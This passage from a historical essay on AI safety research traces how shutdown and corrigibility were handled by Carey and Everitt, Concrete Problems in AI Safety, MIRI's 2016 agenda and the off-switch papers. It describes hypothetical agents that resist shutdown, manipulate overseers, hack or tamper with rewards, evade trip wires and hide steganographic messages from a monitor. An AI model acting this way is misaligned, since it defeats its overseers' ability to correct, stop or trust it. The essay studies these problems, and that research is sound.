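- Caution: a shutdown at any time leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero. This stops an agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

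An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt proved that such an agent never has a negative expected value for the human. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. The result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, and because the agent is cautious, always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

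Suppose a conversation with a chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the rest, and a shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that manipulates no one and always obeys is worth 0.5 on average. Another chatbot manipulates users into giving the wrong instruction, works out what is good for them, and does the opposite of what they ask, so it is also worth 0.5. Carey and Everitt call the manipulative chatbot "shutdown aligned" because it shuts down when it should, but it is not shutdown instructable. If its users came to care only about being obeyed, it would be worth −1 because it disobeys all of them.

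Safe interruptibility guarantees none of the three conditions. A learner that obeys 99 per cent of interruptions is not fully obedient, even if that figure is still rising. Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not require an agent to keep its operators informed enough to know when to interrupt. The definition also applies to every interruption policy, including those that leave people worse off, so it does not ensure caution.

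Carey and Everitt classified interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, and traced the weaknesses of indifference to different conditions. An improved version, causal indifference, makes an agent prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence whether the request comes. The agent then has a reason to build machines that can stop, but not to keep the human properly informed.

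Even shutdown instructability differs slightly from corrigibility as described in 2015. Soares and colleagues focused on what an agent attempts, while Carey and Everitt judged its behaviour and the consequences, which are easier to test. Carey and Everitt's definition still permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, if the overall result was good enough for a vigilant human to let it continue.

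The new definitions are also hard to apply. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human, and designers who could specify that would need a shutdown button much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledged this and suggested approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties for effects that are hard to reverse. They expected some existing methods to fall short, because their guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability one.

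## Why does Concrete Problems in AI Safety have no section on shutdown?

In June 2016, the month Orseau and Armstrong presented their theorems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems for people who work on machine learning. Shutdown is not one of them. It gets a single sentence, in a list of ideas for limiting side effects, and the paper doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the paper sorts accidents by the design mistake that causes them, which leaves no obvious place for what people do after the mistake.

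### Five ways to cause an accident

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine-learning system because its designers specified the wrong objective function, were careless about the learning process, or made some other error in building it. An objective function is the formula that scores what a system does, such as a reward function. The definition excludes deliberate misuse.

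They grouped the problems by the point at which the design goes wrong, and illustrated all of them with a robot that cleans an office:

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
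| The objective is right, but checking it often costs too much | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Clean an office with harsh materials that worked in a factory |

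Concrete Problems in AI Safety suggests experiments for every problem. For side effects, it proposes having an agent move a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently in every episode, to see whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

All five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are about building the system right. Its scheme has no category like "control" in the 2015 research priorities, which covered fixing a system after building it wrong.

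### The sentence on shutdown

Amodei and colleagues listed several ways to limit side effects. Designers could penalise changes to the environment, penalise the agent for gaining influence, or make it uncertain about its reward. Another group of ideas, "multi-agent approaches", starts from the observation that the agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The concern is harm to other people's interests, so the agent should understand those interests.

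*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as its first example, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. It adds that the same concept could help prevent an agent from blocking a human who tries to shut it down when it misbehaves. In brackets, it calls shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right". It cites *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *The Off-Switch*, evidently an early version of the paper that Russell's group posted five months later. The next sentence returns to side effects.

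No form of the word "corrigible" appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or its 170 references, which do not include MIRI's *Corrigibility*. The paper cites two of Armstrong's papers on indifference, *Utility Indifference* and *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, but only in a survey of related work, as research on how future AI systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences.

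Concrete Problems in AI Safety was almost certainly written with knowledge of the shutdown problem. It cites the 2015 research priorities, which have a paragraph on corrigible systems. It also thanks Orseau for detailed feedback and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the off-switch work, for helpful discussions. Olah and Christiano, who cowrote it, both took part in the debate about utility indifference at some point.

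Concrete Problems in AI Safety covers parts of the shutdown problem in its discussion of side effects. The simplest penalty measures how far the world has moved from its starting state. An agent with this penalty would resist changes from any source, including other agents' actions, such as a person switching it off. A better penalty compares the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't being passive. Soares and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they asked what a safe shutdown would be for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

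### Correction as feedback

Concrete Problems in AI Safety treats much of what MIRI had called correction as feedback. In its example of a cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody has time to do that after every cleaning, so designers rely instead on signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased.

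Amodei and colleagues suggested "semi-supervised" reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only some of the time but has to do well all of the time. In one version, the agent can choose which rewards to see. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point each time the user looks pleased. Cleaning properly takes an hour, sweeping the mess under the rug takes half an hour, and the user looks pleased either way, so the robot gets twice as many points per hour by using the rug. Now suppose the true reward is 1 for a clean office and 0 for a hidden mess, and the user checks under the rug after every tenth job. The robot can learn from those checks that hiding the mess gets no true reward, even when the user looks pleased.

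Concrete Problems in AI Safety predicts that this arrangement would encourage the agent to communicate openly, because hiding things would spoil the easily obtained signals it uses to predict its reward. That covers part of MIRI's second criterion, which forbids deceiving the programmers. It works only as long as the inspections are reliable, since a robot that finds a hiding place nobody checks regains its incentive to hide things. Because the feedback is about the quality of the work, it also gives the robot no particular reason to accept being switched off.

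Scalable oversight is directly linked to the 2015 grants. It restates, in the vocabulary of machine learning, the problem of costly human approval that Christiano had described to the Future of Life Institute, which partly funded his work on the paper. The paper's discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay by a coauthor, apparently Christiano.

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei described a follow-up. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, showed a person two video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to fit a reward function to the answers and trained the agent to maximise it, and the person then judged new clips. This lets people keep correcting the objective during training, which a stop button alone cannot do. It leaves open how a more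 capable agent would respond if it could influence the answers.

Another suggestion was to let a top-level agent delegate tasks to subagents and reward them for finishing. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues observed that the subagents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent might not serve people's. This concern is close to MIRI's fourth criterion, that a corrigible agent may create only corrigible agents. But Amodei and colleagues did not ask whether the subagents would stop if someone stopped the top-level agent.

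### Who calls for help?

The sections on exploration and unfamiliar situations also describe people the agent can consult. The agent could check with a human before trying something risky, but Amodei and colleagues saw that it might need to check too often, or act too fast for anyone to judge. It would also have to recognise which actions were dangerous and find something safe to do while it waited. A system that noticed its inputs were unlike its training data could ask for information too, although it might not know what to ask, and in an emergency there might be no time.

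In all these cases the machine determines when to involve a person. An off switch is for when a person notices a problem that the machine has missed. A machine that is confident in a wrong answer won't ask for help. Google's photo software, which had been trained mostly on pictures of white people, labelled a Black person as a gorilla, and Amodei told Wiblin that it gave no warning that it was on dangerous ground.

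Concrete Problems in AI Safety also discusses automatic overrides. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to abandon its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Orseau and Armstrong would call this an interruption, and it might bias what the helicopter learns about flying low. Concrete Problems objects only that designers can't foresee every danger that would call for an override. It doesn't discuss the effect on learning, although one of the two papers it cites on shutdown is about that effect.

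### Tampering with the reward

The passages closest to MIRI's concerns are in the section on reward hacking. Like Russell and LaVictoire, Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent could tamper with whatever computes its reward. They were particularly concerned about cases where a human helps to supply the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Coercing someone into giving a reward and keeping someone away from an off switch are both ways of manipulating an overseer, but they didn't connect the two in this section.

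They proposed about ten remedies, several of which bear on correction:

- Variable indifference. The agent would maximise its reward without trying to change what the reward function is or to manipulate people. The authors pictured this as routing the pressure of optimisation around parts of the environment, and thought a real solution would be useful throughout AI safety.
- Trip wires. Designers would plant a weakness that an agent with the right values would leave alone, watch it, and stop the agent at once if it took advantage.
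- Reward pretraining. Designers would fix the reward function before the agent starts to act, so that the agent could not influence it.
- Model lookahead. The agent would lose reward for planning to replace its reward function.

Variable indifference is the paper's closest idea to Armstrong's utility indifference, which can be seen as the case where the variable is a button or a change of goal. The paper's paragraph on variable indifference has no formula and doesn't cite Armstrong, but its warning that the agent must be indifferent to the right variable also applies to his method. For example, an agent might not care what a camera shows of its off switch but still care about the switch itself.

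A trip wire detects bad behaviour, but relying on one assumes that people can then stop the agent, and the shutdown problem is that they may not be able to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warns that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere. Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on the same ability to behave well while someone is watching.

The last two remedies could make correction harder. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the reward function can't learn any more after pretraining, so any mistake in it stays. They didn't mention that model lookahead has a similar drawback. Unless its penalty exempted changes by the designers, an agent might lose reward for cooperating with them.

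These proposals address some kinds of deception and manipulation and give people several ways to supply information. None of them requires an agent to accept a new objective that conflicts with its current one, to report a broken switch, or to preserve its makers' ability to correct it when it builds something new.

### Why the authors may have left it out

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without extreme superintelligence scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They also wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. None of these remarks is about shutdown, so using them to explain its absence is inference.

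The difficulty of running experiments on shutdown does not fully explain its omission. The algorithms in Orseau and Armstrong's theorems could run on an ordinary computer, and Riedl and Harrison soon tested a learner in a small grid with an off button. Such a grid would have been no harder to build than the toy environment with vases that Concrete Problems suggests.

MIRI's version of the problem was less suited to experiment, because it concerned an agent that knows about its shutdown button and plans around it. In Conn's (2016) *Transcript*, Amodei described a "tactical" disagreement with people who worried about long-term risks. He valued being able to test a system for a problem, find one part of it but not another, and try again. Researchers could test little about shutdown on the learning systems of 2016. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out, designers who find that an ad-placement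 system is misbehaving can replace it and lose only some revenue.

The intended readers may also have influenced the choice of topics, though this is a guess. Amodei told Wiblin that machine-learning researchers largely took AI safety to be about machines that would "malevolently rise up", or worried that talk of safety would feed such fears. Amodei called this a silly state of affairs and wanted research that did not prey on those fears. Olah (2016) similarly wrote in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The announcement describes the five problems and does not mention shutdown. A machine that resists being switched off is close to the story Amodei and Olah wanted to avoid, and journalists were writing about Google's "kill switch" that same month.

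There is better evidence that the authors chose problems people could agree on. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders, a speaker who is evidently Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems people found reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. Olah spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to win support for publishing it. Safe exploration already had a large literature by then, while work on shutdown consisted mainly of a few workshop papers and one new conference paper.

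*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably has no section on shutdown mainly because it sorts accidents by cause. If a robot blocks its off switch, its designers made their mistake earlier, when they gave it an objective that made staying on worthwhile. The paper therefore puts this resistance under side effects, with other harmful results of a wrong objective. The drawback is that a list of causes doesn't help people correct a system when one of the five problems is still unsolved, which is when they need to correct it.

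Concrete Problems in AI Safety is concerned with correction, even though it has no section on shutdown. It gives growing autonomy as one reason for its research, because systems that control things directly can do harm that people cannot necessarily "correct or oversee". Amodei also told Wiblin that the five problems did not include everything that could go wrong with powerful systems, and that some dangers were almost certainly specific to such systems. Amodei was less confident that anyone could identify those dangers yet, and called them "higher hanging fruit".

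### Reception and criticism

Early responses were warm, though some came from people close to the authors. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone for the field and its list "comprehensive (though likely non-exhaustive)". Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had given the authors detailed feedback, presented the paper as the successor to the interruptibility paper. At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it to anyone who wanted to know whether the risks of advanced AI were tractable. His post, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers.

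Praise from Oren Etzioni counts for more because he had publicly argued against long-term worries about AI. Amodei told Conn that a news article had quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness and were pleased to see problems a researcher could write a paper about.

The follow-up work kept to the problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By January 2017, Amodei had demonstrations of reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, described in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (2017). In the best-known one, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit targets indefinitely, and never finished the race.

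Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, is far more critical in *What just happened?*. Ngo sees the paper as an early step towards a pragmatic, experimental style of alignment research that ended up helping companies build more powerful AI. The main example is training with human feedback, which grew out of research on oversight and was used to train ChatGPT. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that progress on semi-supervised learning would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of its effect on safety. They presented this as an advantage, but Ngo considers it the problem. This criticism is about how companies later used the research, and doesn't show that the five problems were badly chosen.

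In the Anthropic conversation, Olah said that the list of problems in Concrete Problems in AI Safety had not held up very well and that these were "not really the right problems". He thought the paper had mattered because it built a consensus that there was something real to take seriously.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five categories with real failures and found that the categories missed much of what had gone wrong. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car hadn't distinguished the white side of the truck from the sky, so it didn't brake or give a warning. The driver could have overridden it but was not prepared to act, and investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while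 its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on their operators but rarely used it.

In both cases a person could have stopped the car. Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research focuses too much on the developer's control of the machine and too little on how companies, users and bystanders interact with it. They call the Tesla driver's override "safe interruptibility", a term they use more loosely than Orseau and Armstrong did, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

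Some of their other examples fall outside the paper's subject. One is a lawsuit over customers' viewing records that Netflix had deliberately released. Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy, fairness and misuse as separate problems that also needed urgent work. They had also foreseen that people might be too slow to supervise a machine. But they treated human attention mainly as something a machine should use sparingly, and the Tesla driver's attention lapsed partly because the car seemed to need so little of it.

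Neither MIRI's five requirements nor Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility requires anyone to be ready to stop the agent, so a section on shutdown based on the research of the time would not have filled this gap.

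## Where did shutdown go in MIRI's machine-learning agenda?

MIRI published a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in July 2016, a month after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The 2014 agenda had listed corrigibility as a separate problem. The 2016 agenda, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, mentions it only once in the main text, in brackets, as "a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives". The section on averting instrumental incentives, the last of eight topics, uses shutdown as the main example of a wider problem, which is how to build a system that has no reason to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist a new goal.

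### The eight topics

Jessica Taylor led the project at MIRI and wrote the agenda with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk from August 2016, Taylor gave three assumptions behind the agenda: that future AI systems will resemble more powerful versions of present-day machine learning, that general AI is likely within a couple of decades, and that building it for limited tasks such as curing cancer is a good idea. Taylor was not confident that all three were true. A commenter on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* called this scenario relatively pessimistic, because it leaves little time for research and the systems would be no more principled than deep learning.

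These are the topics, each stated as something a system should do:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: notice when the training data do not settle a case, and ask a person.
2. Robust human imitation: imitate people who are doing complex and difficult work.
3. Informed oversight: act in ways that an overseer can accurately judge.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: put a real sandwich in the room, instead of fooling the camera that looks for one.
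5. Conservative concepts: learn what a screwdriver is without accepting freakish examples, such as a minute one.
6. Impact measures: reach the goal with few side effects.
7. Mild optimization: stop once the goal is achieved well enough.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: have no default reason to manipulate people or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues used two terms from the 2014 agenda to divide the research into value specification, which means getting the objective right, and error tolerance, which means staying safe when the objective is wrong. For example, someone who asks a system for a cure for Parkinson's disease might approve of a plan to rent computers for the search, but not of one that spreads robotic laboratories everywhere and damages the biosphere. Better value specification would make the biosphere part of the objective, while error tolerance would keep the system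 from doing anything so drastic even if its designers had forgotten to include it.

The line between value specification and error tolerance is blurry, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledged. They gave ambiguity identification as an example of value specification in the 2014 agenda, while MIRI put it under error tolerance when announcing the new agenda.

The agenda also required methods to work for systems far more capable than those of 2016, so a method could not depend on a system failing to discover something it could find out. An agent that leaves its off switch alone only because it plans as if nobody will press the switch does not meet this requirement.

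### One method against all the incentives

Early in the agenda, Taylor and colleagues wrote that a learner can have an incentive to hide faults in its objective. They gave this as a reason to study objectives that remove such incentives and systems that do not optimise too hard.

Their eighth topic starts from Omohundro's argument about instrumental incentives. They thought it difficult to write a practical objective that resists these incentives. They credited *Corrigibility* and *Safely Interruptible Agents* with designs that could avert specific incentives, such as the incentive to manipulate a shutdown button. But they thought both approaches had "major shortcomings", and doubted that uncertainty about the objective would be enough either. They hoped for a general method that would remove many incentives at once, including ones nobody had foreseen. It would also remove a system's incentive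 to get around limits on its computing power by having something else in its environment do the computing. Such a method would make it much easier to justify confidence in a system than a separate remedy for each danger would.

Some of these incentives are useful. Renting computers to look for a cure is a way of acquiring resources, and Taylor and colleagues gave it as an example of a plan people might approve of. A general method would have to keep that incentive while removing the incentive to take resources that other people need, and they did not explain how to separate the two. The shutdown problem is much narrower, which is why Soares and colleagues could prove theorems about it. In the talk, Taylor conceded that the general approach "seems difficult, and is very underspecified".

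### Three properties of a switchable objective

Taylor and colleagues still recommended more work on the narrower methods. They described Armstrong's *Utility indifference*, *Corrigibility* and *Safely Interruptible Agents* as ways of combining objectives so that people can switch an agent from one to another. This is accurate for the first two, but in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong overrode the agent's actions without changing its objective.

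Taylor and colleagues wanted a combination of objectives under which the system:

1. has no incentive to cause or prevent a switch of objective;
2. has an incentive to preserve its ability to update its objective in the future;
3. has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that causes a switch.

They knew of no method with all three properties. The list is shorter than the five requirements in *Corrigibility*, but it covers any change of objective. This matters because developers who find a fault will usually want to change the objective and not just turn the system off. The second and third properties address the two known failures of utility indifference: the missing halting feature and the arm that pressed the button.

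The first two properties are hard to combine, because a system that is indifferent to whether people switch its objective gains nothing by repairing a broken switching mechanism. If the repair loses the system 1 point, designers could offset this by awarding 2 points for a working mechanism, but they would then have to define "working". The system could earn the points for a mechanism that functions but that people cannot reach, because the system locked the door to it for some other reason. Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for bad conduct because of loopholes like this.

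The third property, that the agent has reasonable beliefs about the button, rules out the shortcut earlier methods used, which was to make agents indifferent to the button by having them plan as if nobody would press it. Taylor and colleagues hoped that a method with all three properties might also apply to other things a system should have no reason to change, such as how much computing power it has.

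### A system that knows it is flawed

The agenda also suggests building systems that "know they are flawed". Such a system would want to shut down as soon as it realised that people were trying to shut it down, because it would consider them less flawed than itself. Yudkowsky also developed this idea on Arbital.

The simple way to build one is to have the system list the ways it might be flawed, give each a probability, and choose the action that does best on average. Taylor and colleagues objected that the list may itself be flawed. Suppose the system that planned the robotic laboratories has an objective that ignores the biosphere. The operators have noticed this fault, but the system lists only two possible faults, that the objective undervalues money and that it undervalues patients' comfort. The system values its plan at 6 if the first fault is real and 10 if the second is, and it values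 shutting down at 0. Whatever probabilities it gives the two faults, the plan is worth at least 6 on average, so the system has a reason to resist shutdown.

Taylor and colleagues wanted an attempt to shut the system down to be reason enough for it to stop, even if it could find nothing wrong with its plan. They did not know how to make this kind of reasoning precise, but thought doing so could lead to entirely new approaches.

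### Making correction easier or less necessary

Several of the other topics would help people correct a system but would not make the system accept correction. Taylor and colleagues wrote that conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimization would make it easier to design advanced systems that "fail gracefully and admit of online testing and modification". Informed oversight would help people find out what needed correcting.

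Overseeing a system can be hard even for someone more intelligent than the system. A program that writes novels might plagiarise one and reword it, which is easier to do than to detect. In a more extreme example, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to check that A is not sending messages to system C. A can encrypt a message with C's public key and hide it in a picture's least significant bits, which would otherwise be random. Without C's private key, B cannot distinguish the message from noise, however intelligent B is.

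Paul Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with its work, such as a list of the books that a story borrows from. Suppose a copied story earns 9 points if nobody notices, an original one earns 6, and an honest report earns another 4. Writing an original story and reporting honestly then earns 10, more than the 9 for copying and admitting nothing. But if the overseer believes a false report, the copied story earns 13. Taylor and colleagues also did not know what form a report should take if it had to reveal kinds of cheating that the designers had not thought of. This problem differs from scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems*, where the main obstacle is the time and money that human feedback takes. Here feedback may be easy to get, but the system may be deceiving the person who gives it.

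Conservative concepts would reduce how many mistakes need correcting. In MIRI's example, a cooking robot finds little in the fridge and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks someone whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts assumes they are not. The second robot is safe even when nobody is there to ask, but it will reject some good ingredients.

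Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed an impact measure that compares a few important features of the world with how they would probably turn out if the system did nothing. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a system told to build its operator a house might lower its impact score by keeping the operator out, because living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy. They suggested exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal. They also imagined that the penalty could lead a system to use all its resources to stop bystanders from noticing it. Such concealment would make the system harder to correct.

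Mild optimization has the most direct connection to shutdown. In the talk, Taylor described a robot whose only goal is to have a sandwich in the room. Making one gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but like the enchanted broom, it could raise that chance slightly by keeping people from switching it off. If 99.9 per cent were enough, the robot would have no need to prevent shutdown.

A system given a fixed target may still choose an extreme plan, if that is the first one it finds that meets the target. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent certainty might first consider a plan to make as many as physically possible, and accept it. Taylor had proposed "quantilizers", which choose at random from the best 1 per cent of possible actions. If actions drawn at random from the whole range do 0.001 units of harm on average, those in the best 1 per cent can do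 at most 0.1 on average, a hundred times as much. This limit is useful only if random actions are very safe, so the main difficulty is finding a range of actions that is safe enough and whose best 1 per cent are likely to accomplish the task.

Mild optimization also depends partly on the eighth topic. Designers might limit a system's abilities so that it could do its task only moderately well, but the system could undo the limit by modifying itself or acquiring more computing power. The limit would be much more reliable if the system had no incentive to do so.

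### How the topics match the other agendas

MIRI published a rough guide to how the three agendas overlap. Combined with the remark about corrigibility in the new agenda, it gives these matches:

| MIRI's 2014 agenda | MIRI's 2016 agenda | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Distributional shift |
| Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking |
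| Domesticity | Impact measures | Negative side effects |
| Corrigibility | Averting instrumental incentives | No match |
| No match | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| No match | Human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization | No match |
| No match | No match | Safe exploration |

The 2014 agenda had three error-tolerance problems. In the machine-learning agenda, domesticity became its own topic under a new name, and corrigibility and utility indifference became part of the eighth topic.

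MIRI described the new agenda as falling between its 2014 agenda, which started with the problems that people understood least, and *Concrete Problems*, which started with the long-term problems that applied most to existing systems. Taylor and colleagues wrote that they spent less time than Amodei and colleagues on extending existing research and more on surveying entirely new directions. But when Taylor explained the agenda to a general audience, she presented the danger of a robot preventing its own shutdown as a negative side effect, the heading under which *Concrete Problems* had also mentioned shutdown.

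MIRI had not decided that corrigibility mattered less. In an online question session that October, a lawyer suggested that the legal system could help with corrigibility and value learning. MIRI (2016) replied that a system which had fully learned what people want would be corrigible anyway. The difficult part, it said, was making the system corrigible before it had finished learning, when it could not yet be corrigible "for the right reasons".

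### What became of the agenda

MIRI at first planned to spend about half its research time on the new agenda. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for the August talk, lists Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch as the research fellows focusing on it. Ryan Carey, a data scientist, joined the machine-learning team that year, according to a MIRI newsletter reposted by the Future of Life Institute (2016).

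Progress on error tolerance was poor. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Nate Soares rated progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He had predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, but gave it a 1 both times. He predicted another 1 for 2017. Logical uncertainty, grouped with the study of agents that are part of their own world, scored 5 in both years. The ratings depended on the largest technical result in each area, so they could miss a series of small advances. Error tolerance covers more than shutdown, but shutdown had been its best-developed problem.

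In the same post, MIRI reported that its staff now thought general AI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035 and to resemble present-day machine learning. The new agenda was meant for this scenario, so the change in view should have made it more important, but the people working on it left. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a shift in research priorities and the departure of Taylor, who led the agenda, and LaVictoire, who had written the corrigibility grant proposal with Stuart Russell. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects, on good terms, and that this was the main reason MIRI's spending had differed from its plans.

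MIRI also gave a scientific reason. It had found the problems "less obviously tractable" than its other work, though it still considered them highly important and returned to them regularly. The two explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Work on the agenda had lasted only about a year when its leader left, so the slow progress is weak evidence that the problems were intractable.

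Error tolerance then disappeared as a category. In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2017) divided its theoretical work into four areas and put most of the machine-learning agenda under "robust delegation", which means handing tasks to another agent that one can trust. MIRI later gave robust delegation a 4 for 2017, after predicting a 1. For 2015 and 2016 it listed a 3 and a 4, the scores it had earlier given to Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. It left out the low scores for error tolerance, so the 4 for 2017 does not show that work on error tolerance had recovered. The significant progress that year was on trusting a smarter successor and on what goes wrong when a measure becomes a target. MIRI listed Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a criticism of work by Russell's group, among other noteworthy results.

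MIRI's new projects involved more programming but were not a return to the machine-learning agenda. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It mentioned corrigibility once, in a list of ideas that MIRI had helped to develop. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside reviewer who had considered MIRI's turn towards machine learning a mistake concluded from MIRI's publications that the change had been smaller than expected.

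Some public work on correction continued. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed a post called *Addressing Three Problems with Counterfactual Corrigibility* among its new research. But Soares announced that MIRI would now keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them, so readers could no longer tell from its publications how much work it was doing on shutdown.

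## What did the off-switch papers at IJCAI prove?

MIRI had tried to remove a machine's incentive to resist correction, while Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley looked for an incentive to accept it. The group presented two papers on this at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2017. *The Off-Switch Game* proved that a robot unsure of what a person wants never does worse, on average, by letting that person switch it off, as long as the person always chooses correctly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* proved that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that learns the person's preferences can serve that person better by occasionally disobeying.

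### A shared goal that only the human knows

Both papers build on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the game with a shared reward function that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had cited. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, on the assumption that they act more or less optimally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goal. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are.

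In CIRL, the robot receives the same reward as the human. At the start, the human learns the value of a parameter, θ, that fixes the reward function, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody has programmed either as a goal.

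Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used office supplies to illustrate why a human might act differently when a robot is learning from her. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that staples were better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that understands the hint that their values are close makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

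Another experiment tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. One simulated human took the most rewarding path, and another took a path chosen to show the robot where the rewards were. Robots that watched the teaching path did better afterwards, whether the reward depended on three features of the map or ten.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work, later described CIRL as the simplest kind of "assistance game" and as mainly a tool for analysis. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said that building a system of that time as the solution to such a game would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need to track.

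### From indifference to a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell presented an early version of the off-switch model on 8 June 2016, according to the programme of the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, which MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute. The slides for the talk, *The Off Switch*, quote MIRI's four criteria for corrigibility and add that an agent should also be "functional". A machine that immediately turns itself off is corrigible in a trivial sense but useless.

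The talk explained why a fixed reward function makes it hard to have both. As in MIRI's shutdown problem, the robot prefers to bypass the human if being off is worth less than doing its task, and to switch itself off if it's worth more. Leaving the decision to the human is worth an average of the two. An average is never higher than the larger value, so the robot never strictly prefers to wait for the human.

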